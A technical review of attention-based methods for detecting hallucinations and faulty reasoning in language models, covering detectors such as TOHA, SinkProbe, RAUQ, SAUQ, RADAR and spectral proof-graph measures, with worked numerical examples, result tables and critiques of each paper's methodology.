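Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, designed TOHA to detect hallucinations in answers based on a supplied document. TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them and sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero. It then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. TOHA divides this total, called the topological divergence, by the number of response tokens to get an attention head's score. A high score means that the response is only weakly connected to the prompt.

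If token 1 in the example is the prompt, the distances are 0.3 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.4 between 1 and 3, and 0.9 between 2 and 3. The two shortest links both lead to the prompt, so the divergence is 0.7, or 0.35 per response token. If token 3 swaps its first two weights, giving 0.1 to the prompt and 0.6 to token 2, it connects through token 2 at a distance of 0.4, and the divergence is still 0.7. Token 3's lookback ratio would drop sharply, however, because its weight on the prompt falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

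TOHA doesn't train a classifier. It uses a small labelled set to find up to ten attention heads whose scores differ most between hallucinated and grounded answers, then averages those heads' scores. Fifty labelled examples were enough for stable results. With Mistral-7B, its AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD, 0.89 on CoQA and 0.76 on MS MARCO, but only 0.66 on XSum and 0.60 on another set of news summaries. A simple entropy measure computed from the model's output probabilities did as well or better on the two summary sets, at 0.71 and 0.60.

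In the selected heads, hallucinated answers often attended strongly to the first token. Many of these heads are among the model's strongest copying heads, which match the current pattern to an earlier occurrence and default to the first token when there is no match. Bazarova and colleagues therefore tried averaging the top four copying heads, which requires no hallucination labels. On CoQA, this scored 0.89 with LLaMA-2-7B and 0.77 with Mistral-7B.

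But the first token is part of the prompt, so strong attention to it shortens the links and lowers the divergence. Hallucinated answers can therefore score higher only if these heads give the first token less weight than they give to the words they copy in grounded answers.

### Sink scores

Attention to the first token is the most familiar case of an attention sink. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) built their detector, SinkProbe, on the sink score, the mean weight a token receives from itself and all later tokens:

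sᵢ = (1 / (T − i + 1)) Σᵤ aᵤᵢ, where u runs from i to T

(The paper divides by T − i, which is the right count only if token numbers start at zero.) This is the same column mean as dᵢᵢ, so the Laplacian eigenvalues are sink scores minus self-attention:

λᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ

The identity is exact, but the two detectors aren't equivalent. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue is never positive, however strong a sink it is. SinkProbe usually gives that token the highest score, while LapEigvals may discard the token's eigenvalue because it keeps only the largest ones.

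Binkowski and colleagues (2026) also connect sinks to three other detectors, but those detectors' scores only tend to vary with sink strength. Because each row of attention weights sums to one, a strong sink tends to reduce later tokens' weight on themselves, which lowers AttentionScore, and to supply the short links in TOHA's graph. But swapping token 3's first two weights in the example changes the sink scores of the first two tokens from 0.77 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.45, while AttentionScore stays at −0.80 and the divergence stays at 0.7.

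A sink in the prompt raises the lookback ratio because it counts as context, while a sink in the answer lowers it. The SinkProbe paper puts attention to the response in the numerator, which gives one minus the ratio that Chuang and colleagues defined, so a high ratio in that paper corresponds to a low one under their definition.

SinkProbe takes the largest sink scores from every head and layer and trains a logistic regression on them. The paper compares it with six other attention-based detectors on seven question sets, including two of maths problems, GSM8K and UMWP. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked them. Each cell gives SinkProbe's AUROC followed by that of the best other detector:

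| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 (4B) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.845 / 0.835 | 0.854 / 0.845 | 0.824 / 0.826 | 0.811 / 0.841 |
| HaluEval | 0.847 / 0.846 | 0.846 / 0.835 | 0.890 / 0.881 | 0.849 / 0.837 |
| NQ-Open | 0.758 / 0.754 | 0.821 / 0.820 | 0.789 / 0.787 | 0.787 / 0.782 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.769 / 0.765 | 0.764 / 0.780 | 0.798 / 0.787 | 0.790 / 0.783 |
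| TriviaQA | 0.835 / 0.827 | 0.877 / 0.866 | about 0.88 / 0.874 | 0.878 / 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.785 / 0.771 | 0.761 / 0.797 | 0.778 / 0.775 | 0.821 / 0.811 |
| UMWP | 0.757 / 0.809 | 0.896 / 0.877 | 0.879 / 0.838 | 0.876 / 0.866 |

SinkProbe is best in 23 of 28 cases, but usually by about 0.01 or less. The paper reports its result for whichever of nine feature counts worked best, while the lookback ratio and TOHA's divergence have no such setting. Choosing the best count could account for some of the wins, since the margins are so small. The largest gap is a loss on UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, where the probe on log self-attention beat SinkProbe by 0.052, scoring 0.809.

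The results do support the weaker claim that a few column means per head contain about as much usable signal as the more elaborate graph features. Most of SinkProbe's performance comes from fewer than ten scores per head. When Binkowski and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, it kept between 38 of 6,720 features and 510 of 12,800, depending on the model and dataset. The top sink was almost always in the prompt, typically the marker that begins the text. Lower-ranked sinks often fell in the answer, especially on GSM8K. Most were special markers, spaces or punctuation.

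### Do the value vectors matter?

The first token's value vector is often small, so the token adds little to a head's output despite its high attention weight. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that their probe relies more on "computationally active" sinks, which combine high attention with large value vectors. At the tokens the probe relied on, they compared the length of the heads' output vectors between hallucinated and correct answers in each layer. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, the difference peaked in the middle layers, where the probe's weights were also large.

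This evidence is indirect because it matches layers rather than individual sinks, and the paper notes that some layers don't fit the pattern. It is also in some tension with the finding that the top-ranked sink, usually the beginning-of-text marker with its small value vector, already provides a strong signal. The paper cautions that none of this shows that sinks cause hallucinations, and suggests testing that by disabling heads or changing how sinks form.

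Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, tested a related idea by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding transformed value vector. Their detector marks individual hallucinated tokens, so they measured F1 (0 to 100). Including vector length raised F1 from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries, but lowered it from 56.3 to 55.6 on question answering and from 55.3 to 55.2 on texts generated from structured data. Vector length therefore doesn't reliably improve on the raw weights, at least for this detector.

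### Entropy and incoming attention

Ogasa and Arase designed three features per head, all computed within the generated text. The first is the average attention a token receives:

μⱼ = (1 / (T − j + 1)) Σᵢ i · aᵢⱼ, where i runs from j to T

This sink score multiplies each attention weight by the number of tokens that share its row, so a token that always gets exactly its even share scores 1, wherever it is in the text. It is based on the idea that later tokens may give little attention to an unreliable one.

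The second feature, outgoing entropy, measures how evenly a token spreads its own attention:

γᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ / ln i

It is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 1 when the weight is equal everywhere. The third row of the example has an entropy of 0.90, and dividing by ln 3 gives 0.82. The third feature, incoming entropy, applies the same idea to a column, to detect tokens that only a few others attend to. (The printed formula divides each weight by its row total instead of its column total, so the result isn't strictly an entropy.)

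A small transformer reads these features for the whole sequence and labels each token. The attention maps come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which wrote none of the test responses. The detector scored higher than a fine-tuned version of the same model on data-to-text (55.3 against 50.4) and summaries (42.7 against 41.6), but lower on question answering (56.3 against 59.7). Average incoming attention alone scored 54.2 on data-to-text and 40.5 on summaries, so the entropies added only one or two points. The lookback detector scored between 0 and 20.5 because it labelled almost everything as supported. This is weak evidence about the lookback ratios, because the probe that used them was a plain logistic regression applied to very unbalanced classes.

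An even simpler entropy feature performs about as well as the Laplacian values. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measures how far each row is from uniform attention as ln T minus the row's entropy. For the third row of the example, that is 1.10 − 0.90 = 0.20. A logistic regression on this feature, averaged over the answer's tokens, scored 0.835 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, against 0.836 for LapEigvals. It scored much higher than LapEigvals on TruthfulQA, 0.906 against 0.829, but that test used only 216 samples. Both LapEigvals figures come from the earlier paper, not from a rerun on the same answers.

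The direction of the effect is unclear here too. Van Dijk suggests that errors may occur with attention concentrated on misleading tokens, or with diffuse attention when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A trained probe can use either pattern, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. The signal is also highly redundant, since removing the 50 most heavily weighted heads raised the TriviaQA score from 0.858 to 0.872.

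### The preceding token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, examine the attention weight from each generated token to the one before it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at the hallucinated word "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. When they averaged these weights over all heads in a layer, the difference between correct and incorrect answers largely disappeared.

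Their method, RAUQ, needs no labels. In each layer from the middle third of the model, it picks the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then combines that weight with the probability pᵢ that the model gave each generated token:

c₁ = p₁

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁ cᵢ₋₁

The layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln cᵢ over the answer, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the layers. Suppose the model generated all three tokens of the example with probability 0.9, and α is 0.2. The weights on the preceding token are 0.7 and then 0.1, so the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.68 to 0.23, even though the model's probabilities stay the same. If the second weight were also 0.7, the last confidence would be 0.56.

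The paper is unclear about which entry of the attention map this is. It defines the weight as a token's attention to the previous token, but elsewhere equates such weights with the map's diagonal, which would make them each token's attention to itself.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measure performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as an operator rejects the most uncertain ones. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over 12 datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translation, and added 0.3% to the running time.

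The paper also added RAUQ's components to AttentionScore, which averaged 0.069 on its own. Restricting it to generated tokens raised the average to 0.101, and selecting heads raised it to 0.144. Adding token probabilities and the step-by-step formula raised it to 0.413, so attention weights alone account for little of RAUQ's performance. For instruction-tuned models, α is 0.9, so attention plays an even smaller role. Replacing the attention weights with a gradient-based measure of importance lowered PRR by only 0.4% on average. Many of the errors that RAUQ rated as certain were common misconceptions, which a model can generate with as much confidence as facts.

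### Spectra that correct for sinks

If nearly all tokens attend to the same sink, they receive nearly the same vector, and the head passes on little that distinguishes one token from another. Ordinary spectral measures can fail to detect this. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) shows that when all n tokens put all their weight on the first, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, where A is the attention matrix, is n, which looks like a very strong flow of information.

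Their alternative, the token difference operator, divides by the attention each token receives. The operator is C⁻¹AᵀA, where C is the diagonal matrix of A's column sums. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to a signal that is the same at every token, so it contains no information about how tokens differ. The others measure how much of the difference between tokens remains after the attention step. For the example map, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.22 and 0.13.

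Viganò and colleagues summarise the spectrum as (Σλ)² / (n Σλ²), which is 1 if every direction survives fully and 1/n if only the constant one does. The example gives 0.57. Their uncertainty score, SAUQ, puts this number into RAUQ's formula in place of the weight on the preceding token and selects heads by a similar measure. Because the rest of the formula is unchanged, the comparison shows fairly directly what the new signal contributes. These are average PRRs on four question-answering and two summarisation datasets:

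| Score | Llama-3.1-8B: questions | Llama-3.1-8B: summaries | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Qwen2.5-7B: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy of output probabilities | 0.372 | 0.446 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity | 0.296 | 0.456 | 0.216 | 0.381 |
| Best method using ten sampled answers | 0.421 | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.359 |
| AttentionScore | 0.083 | −0.686 | 0.051 | 0.119 |
| RAUQ | 0.368 | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.332 |
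| SAUQ | 0.383 | 0.507 | 0.372 | 0.358 |

SAUQ is clearly ahead on Llama's summaries. On Qwen's summaries, it beats RAUQ but not the two measures that use only output probabilities, and it falls behind RAUQ on Qwen's answers to questions. Viganò and colleagues suggest that Qwen has weaker sinks, which would leave SAUQ less to correct. AttentionScore ranked Llama's summaries in largely the wrong order, scoring −0.686. It scored −0.998 on XSum alone, but Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 0.036 for the same method, model and dataset. Its results therefore seem to depend heavily on the setup.

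The corrected spectrum doesn't consistently beat the Laplacian values in trained probes either. Following the LapEigvals protocol with Llama-3.1-8B, Viganò and colleagues trained a probe on the 16 largest eigenvalues per head. LapEigvals did better on CoQA (0.852 against 0.824) and TriviaQA (0.892 against 0.873), and the two tied on GSM8K at 0.866. The corrected eigenvalues did better on TruthfulQA (0.845 against 0.810), but the probe on log self-attention also beat LapEigvals there, with 0.836. The Laplacian values also take much less computation, since they require only column means and the diagonal.

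The same paper gives reason to doubt that sinks explain all these detectors. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, most standard attention measures correlated with the sink score, but the entropy of the Laplacian eigenvalues correlated least. Each eigenvalue contains a sink score, but subtracting self-attention and dividing by the number of later tokens apparently removes much of the sink's influence on the entropy.

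## How correct answers attend to the reasoning before them

The lookback ratio falls as a model attends more to its own output, but in multi-step reasoning that output contains most of what the final answer depends on. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, for a question of a few dozen tokens.

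Suppose a question says that Ana buys six tickets at $4 each and pays with a $50 note. The model first writes that the tickets cost $24, then works out the change. The number 24 appears only in the trace, so a head that retrieves it has to attend to generated text. This lowers the head's lookback ratio even though the model is doing the subtraction correctly.

Measurements on real traces fit this. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K test set. They measured last-layer attention from the answer tokens to the opening part of the model's output, which in many traces is an "echo", a restatement of the question. Among traces with an echo, this attention averaged 0.137 in the 628 correct ones and 0.105 in the 357 wrong ones. Among those without, it averaged 0.133 in the 191 correct ones and 0.099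 in the 143 wrong ones. In both groups, it was about a third higher in correct traces. The correct and wrong traces aren't matched for problem difficulty, so easier problems may explain part of the gap. Echoes also blur the lookback ratio's distinction between prompt and generated text, since an echo is generated text whose content comes from the prompt.

More attention to earlier reasoning isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified the earlier steps that each late step of a trace attended to most, and counted how many had an abnormal "reasoning score", which measures how much the model's next-token predictions change across its late layers. They interpret very low scores as shallow pattern-matching and very high ones as overthinking. In balanced sets of maths, science and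 multi-hop questions, wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attended more to abnormal steps than correct traces did. But the measure doesn't show whether those steps are wrong, and it relies on hidden states as well as attention.

### The order in which an answer draws on the trace

*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined how answer tokens attend to the reasoning trace in distilled DeepSeek R1 models, using 100 samples per dataset and model. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions and called the attention from answer to trace "self-reading". They studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K, using middle-to-late layers.

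Their main measure is the centroid, the average position in the trace that an answer token attends to. For answer token i and a trace of T tokens:

share: pᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖ, where k runs over the trace

centroid: yᵢ = Σⱼ (j / T) pᵢⱼ

Suppose the trace has four tokens and an early answer token gives them weights of 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the centroid is 0.425. If a later answer token gives the same weights in reverse order, its centroid is 0.825. The centroid doesn't show how much attention the trace gets in total, because the weights are divided by their sum, which is 0.2 in both cases. A centroid near the middle can also come from attention split between the two ends.

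In correct solutions, the centroid usually moved from the start of the trace towards its end as the answer progressed. The answer tokens also repeatedly attended to a few important places, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. Chen and colleagues measured the drift by the correlation between a token's position in the answer and its centroid, and by the centroid's distance from a diagonal line.

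To test the link with correctness, three annotators judged whether solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the pattern. A solution counted only if all three agreed.

| Sample | Correct, pattern present | Correct, pattern absent | Wrong, pattern present | Wrong, pattern absent | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| 50 correct and 50 wrong | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 | 0 |

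In the balanced sample, the pattern matched correctness in 94 of 100 cases. In the random sample, 35 solutions lacked the pattern and 12 of those were correct, so flagging solutions without it as incorrect would be wrong about a third of the time.

These are human judgments of a visual pattern, and Chen and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the centroid measures themselves. They also don't mention hiding the correctness of the solutions from the annotators, or matching the two groups for length or difficulty. Matching matters because harder problems tend to produce longer traces with more backtracking, which an answer can't follow in a straight line. On the harder MATH500 problems, the diagonal was already less regular in correct solutions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to longer traces and more reflection. The pattern therefore depends partly on the kind of trace, even when the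 answer is right.

### Attention as a filter for reasoning steps

If answers attend most to the steps they need, attention could help a detector ignore the rest of a long trace. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) add up the attention from the last token of the answer to all the tokens in each step. On annotated traces by Qwen3-8B for problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, informative steps received 0.0065 on average, repetitive steps 0.0033 and irrelevant steps 0.0021. Because the score is a sum, a longer step scores higher even if each of its tokens gets the same attention, and the comparison doesn't correct for step length.

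Their method, REDE, uses the attention scores only for training. It treats the steps with the most attention as informative and those with the least as noise, and learns a transformation of the steps' hidden states that separates the two groups. On new traces, it filters steps using the transformed hidden states alone. The table shows AUROCs for two detectors of wrong answers by Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA: a probe trained on labelled answers, and contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels.

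| Steps given to the detector | Labelled probe | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.804 | 0.686 |
| Random selection | 0.746 | 0.632 |
| Selected directly by attention | 0.850 | 0.805 |
| Selected by REDE | 0.864 | 0.873 |

Selecting steps at random hurts both detectors, so shortening the trace doesn't explain the benefit alone. Selecting steps directly by attention provides most of the gain for the labelled probe and nearly two-thirds of it for the other detector. Fang and colleagues suggest that raw attention does worse than REDE because it varies with the length and structure of the trace. An existing step-selection method designed for other purposes scored 0.873 with the labelled probe, slightly above REDE, so attention isn't the only useful guide to which steps matter.

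The same paper tested the detector that Sun and colleagues built on their findings about abnormal steps. The detector scored between 0.57 and 0.65 across two models and four datasets, so those patterns seem fairly weak as signals outside the original experiments.

### Two patterns in the links between steps

Attention from the final answer can't show where a long calculation went off course. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, therefore measure the links between all the steps of a trace. Their measure, Step-Saliency, combines attention with gradients, so it isn't an attention feature in the strict sense. For each generated token t and earlier token k, they multiply the attention weight by the gradient of the token's loss, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would alter the probability of the token the model wrote:

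influence = |aₜₖ × ∂Lₜ/∂aₜₖ|, where Lₜ = −ln p(token t)

They average this over the heads in a layer, scale each row to sum to one, and average again over all pairs of tokens in two steps. Suppose one token has weight 0.6 and gradient 0.1, and another weight 0.1 and gradient −0.9. Their influences are 0.06 and 0.09, so the token with less attention has more influence. Because of the absolute value, the result doesn't show whether more attention would make the written token more or less likely.

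Xu and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces for the same prompts, which controls for the difficulty of the question. They found two patterns in the wrong ones:

- In early layers, influence was concentrated on the current step and its neighbours, with little from the question or the first steps. The authors call this Shallow Lock-in.
- In late layers, the influence of the reasoning steps faded faster than in correct traces. The closing summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. They call this Deep Decay.

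Both patterns appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B. The paper presents them as maps and curves but doesn't report an AUROC or the number of traces compared, so it's unclear how well the patterns would identify an individual wrong trace.

Using the same prompts doesn't control for trace length. Each row sums to one, so if a trace doubles in length and the summary's total dependence on it stays the same, the average link per token halves. The summaries of longer wrong traces could therefore appear to have weaker links to the reasoning. But length alone wouldn't explain why the steps and summaries of wrong traces depended more on themselves.

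### Logical validity in a single head

The query-key score allows much tighter control over length and difficulty because researchers have tested it on short, generated logic problems. Spectral and curvature measures summarise the whole attention graph of a proof, but this score uses just one number from one head. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, give a model some premises and a statement, then add "true" or "false" as the answer. For each option, they take the dot product of the answer token's query and the key at the end of the statement:

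score(answer) = q(answer) · k(statement)

If a head gives 5 for "true" and 2 for "false", it predicts "true". The calculation omits positional encoding and the softmax. The two queries belong to different rows of the attention map, so the softmax would normalize their scores by different totals, each including any attention sink. Raw scores avoid this problem, but they don't show how much attention the statement received.

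Tulchinskii and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on ProntoQA-OOD, which uses invented words such as "numpus" so that a model can't rely on facts about the world. They chose the best attention head for each setting on 600 examples and tested it on 2,752 to 6,364 others. Each statement also appeared in negated form with the opposite answer, so true and false cases had nearly the same length and difficulty. The table compares the accuracy of the best head with that of the model's own preference for "true" or "false".

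| Model | One rule, 1 step: head / model | One rule, 5 steps: head / model | Mixed rules, 5 steps: head / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2 / 98.7 | 84.2 / 63.0 | 70.7 / 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.8 / 98.4 | 86.8 / 87.8 | 70.5 / 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.2 / 85.0 | 81.0 / 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 97.6 | 86.3 / 82.5 |

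A single head can be much more accurate than the model's output on longer problems, but offers little improvement on one-step problems. The comparison somewhat favours the head, because the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The head is also selected using labelled examples, while the model's output gets no such tuning.

The chosen heads don't reliably measure validity in general. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a head chosen on ProntoQA-OOD scored 71 to 80% on another logic benchmark, PARARULE Plus, but only 24 to 45% on a third benchmark. A score well below 50% on a balanced test means the head still separates valid from invalid statements, but in the reverse direction.

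To test whether the model relies on these heads, Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of the ten best to zero in Llama-3-8B. On one-step problems with a single rule, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 81.4%, while removing ten random heads lowered it to 84.7%. With mixed rules, removing the best heads raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%. The heads' scores contain information about validity, but the model's answers seem to depend only weakly on the heads.

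### Attention during runaway reasoning

Some failures have nothing to do with a wrong step, because the model simply never stops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, developed RADAR to recognise these cases while the model is still writing. It classifies traces into four states:

- Direct answering: the model reaches an answer without reconsidering anything.
- Effective reflection: it reconsiders one to five times, makes progress and finishes.
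- Excessive reflection: it reconsiders more than five times and adds little.
- Persistent looping: it repeats nearly the same text until it hits the length limit.

A wrong answer can count as direct answering or effective reflection, so RADAR doesn't detect errors. Its three features are the trend in prompt attention share, the similarity between the words that get attention in the prompt and in the output, and the logarithm of the output's length so far.

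The prompt attention share is supposed to be the fraction of the newest token's attention that goes to the prompt, averaged over layers. But the printed formula sums the weights on tokens from the last prompt token onwards, which is nearly the opposite. The discussion is also inconsistent, because high values mean attention to the output for direct answers but attention to the prompt for excessive reflection. This doesn't undermine the classifier's accuracy, since a classifier can use the trend in either direction, but it makes the explanations hard to trust.

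Across five models, including QwQ-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, RADAR assigned the right state 89.8% of the time. But the training traces for each state came from different sources. Direct answers came from GSM8K, for example, and excessive reflection from Recur, an attack that uses misleading prompts to prolong reasoning. RADAR may therefore have partly learned to recognise the type of prompt. When Recur failed to cause runaway reasoning in QwQ-32B and Qwen3.6-27B, RADAR misclassified all of those traces, mostly as excessive reflection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar result on GLM-4.7-Flash reflects a real internal tendency that didn't develop into a loop. In the example they print, the model does keep questioning a calculation it has already settled.

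Output length is another possible shortcut. The authors point out that normal answers averaged about 1,200 to 2,100 tokens, depending on the model, while RADAR's average first alarm came within 1,000 tokens for every attack. RADAR therefore can't simply be flagging long outputs, but they didn't test the classifier without the length feature, or with length alone.

### Before the error or alongside it

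RADAR has the clearest evidence on timing. In successful Recur attacks, its combined confidence in the two runaway states reached 50% after 75 tokens on average, while repetition began after 994. For questions with a missing premise, the figures were 450 and 4,447 tokens. But these prompts were designed or selected to cause trouble, so the early rise in confidence may be a response to the prompt rather than to reasoning that has started to fail.

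For ordinary mistakes, it is less clear whether the irregular attention or the mistake comes first. The centroid describes attention during the final answer, so if the trace already contains the mistake, the irregular pattern comes too late to have caused it. Chen and colleagues did find one case, of a kind they describe as rare, where the trace was right and the answer wrong. In a problem about coloured cubes, the model switched between 22 and 35 before settling on the correct total of 35 in its trace. While it gave the wrong answer, its attention was spread widely over the trace, and the centroid moved back and forth within one region. Step-Saliency covers the whole trace, but Xu and colleagues don't check whether its patterns appear before or after the first wrong step.

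Hao and colleagues inserted an echo of the question into failed reasoning traces, which raised the share of correct answers by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points in two reasoning models but not in a base model. The added text could have helped in ways unrelated to the attention pattern.

Chen and colleagues used their measures to select 700 correct solutions with orderly attention and 700 wrong ones without it, then added the difference between the two groups' average hidden states to the model's own hidden states as it wrote. This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 85.8% to 88.1%. Steering with randomly chosen correct and wrong solutions reached 86.7%, so the attention-based version added at most 1.4 points, or about 18 problems. Attention may not account for all of that gain, because the selection also used other language models' labels of good and bad steps, and the method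 steered the trace and the answer separately. Steering only the answer gave 86.6%, about 11 more problems than no steering, which could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues' intervention, StepFlow, has larger effects. In the first quarter of the layers, StepFlow guarantees a minimum amount of attention to the question while the model reasons, and to the reasoning while the model writes the summary. In the last quarter, it adds a small part of each step's average value vector to the next step. StepFlow raised R1-Distill-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 54.9% to 66.7%, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. Across the 2024 and 2025 competitions, accuracy averaged 70.6% with StepFlow and 65.0% with longer generation that used the same amount of computation.

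StepFlow's gain also depends on where the step boundaries are placed, as random boundaries removed most of it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-OSS-20B scored 65.2% without StepFlow, 70.3% with the detected boundaries and 66.8% with random ones. This supports the idea that links between steps help the model reason, although Xu and colleagues call the causal connection "suggestive rather than formally proved".

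The researchers classified 72% of the mistakes that StepFlow corrected as lost results or forgotten premises. In one case, the model correctly derived the term +36 sin θ and then left it out of the sum. But they don't report how common such mistakes were among all failures, so the figure doesn't show that StepFlow fixes them more often than other kinds. In a problem that StepFlow failed to fix, the model dropped an absolute value in the third step, and the next three steps followed from the wrong constraint. The links between the steps looked healthy and carried the mistake through to the answer.

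## The shape of the attention graph in valid and invalid proofs

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, argues that invalid reasoning detectably changes the attention graph as a whole. Noël reports that a threshold on one number per proof separates valid from invalid mathematical proofs with up to 95.6% accuracy.

### From attention map to graph measures

Noël first turns each attention map A into an undirected graph by averaging it with its transpose Aᵀ, which swaps rows and columns:

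W = (A + Aᵀ) / 2

Noël averages W over the heads in a layer and forms the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of W's row sums. Unlike the Laplacian behind LapEigvals, this one is symmetric, so its eigenvalues depend on the whole graph. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. It is 0 if the tokens form two groups with no links between them, and small if only weak links join the groups.

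The three-token map used earlier has rows (1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its undirected links have weights of 0.35 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.30 between tokens 1 and 3, and 0.05 between tokens 2 and 3. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.42 and 0.98, so the Fiedler value is 0.42.

Noël's other three measures also use the hidden states xᵢ:

- Smoothness is 1 − E / (λ_max Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²), where E = Σ Wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all pairs of tokens and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. It is high when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states.
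- The high-frequency energy ratio projects the hidden states onto the eigenvectors of L and takes the share of their squared length that falls on the upper half of the eigenvalues. Those eigenvectors change sharply between linked tokens.
- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the squared length spreads over all the eigenvectors.

Only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone. With the attention map in the example, the smoothness would be 0.82 if the tokens had the one-number hidden states 1, 1 and 0, but 0.34 if they had 1, 0 and 0. The energy ratio, which works best for most of the models, uses both attention and hidden states, although Noël describes the method as operating on attention structure rather than hidden states.

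The published numbers don't always match the formulas. Smoothness should lie between 0 and 1, but the results include values of 1.012 and −0.144. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) reports that Noël's released code divides E by the squared length of the hidden states, so high values indicate roughness, not smoothness. That could explain the values above 1, but not the negative ones.

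### The proofs and their labels

The proofs come from MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Noël ran 154 valid proofs by people and 300 invalid proofs by language models through each of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A detector that only recognised human writing would get every label right, because people wrote all of the valid proofs and none of the invalid ones.

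Lean sometimes rejects a proof for reasons unrelated to its logic. For example, it ran out of time on a sound proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The proof was a single command telling Lean to do the arithmetic. Noël looked at the proofs that Lean rejected but the spectral method accepted, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them as valid, depending on the model.

This correction is partly circular because it covered only proofs that Lean rejected and the detector accepted, so every relabelled proof turned an apparent detector error into a success. A neutral correction would also have covered the proofs that both rejected. Two raters later audited 51 relabelled proofs, and Noël counts 64.8% of them as logically sound. Another 13.7% were incomplete proofs in which the model admitted failure. The incomplete proofs apparently stayed in the valid class, since the counts of valid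 proofs in the main results include every relabelled proof.

With the new labels, the best combination of measure, layer and threshold for each model reaches 85.9% to 95.6% accuracy when it is chosen and tested on the same proofs. Nested cross-validation, which makes all these choices on one part of the data and tests them on another, gives 82.8% to 85.9%. A single split into training, validation and test sets gives 73.6% to 83.5%, though each test set has only about 90 proofs.

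Noël attributes the gap between the first two ranges to the lack of calibration on the target data. The labels may also contribute, because 7 to 11% of the proofs were relabelled and the paper doesn't specify which labels the cross-validation used. The choice of labels also changes the baseline, since always answering "invalid" scores 66% with the original labels and about 57% with the new ones.

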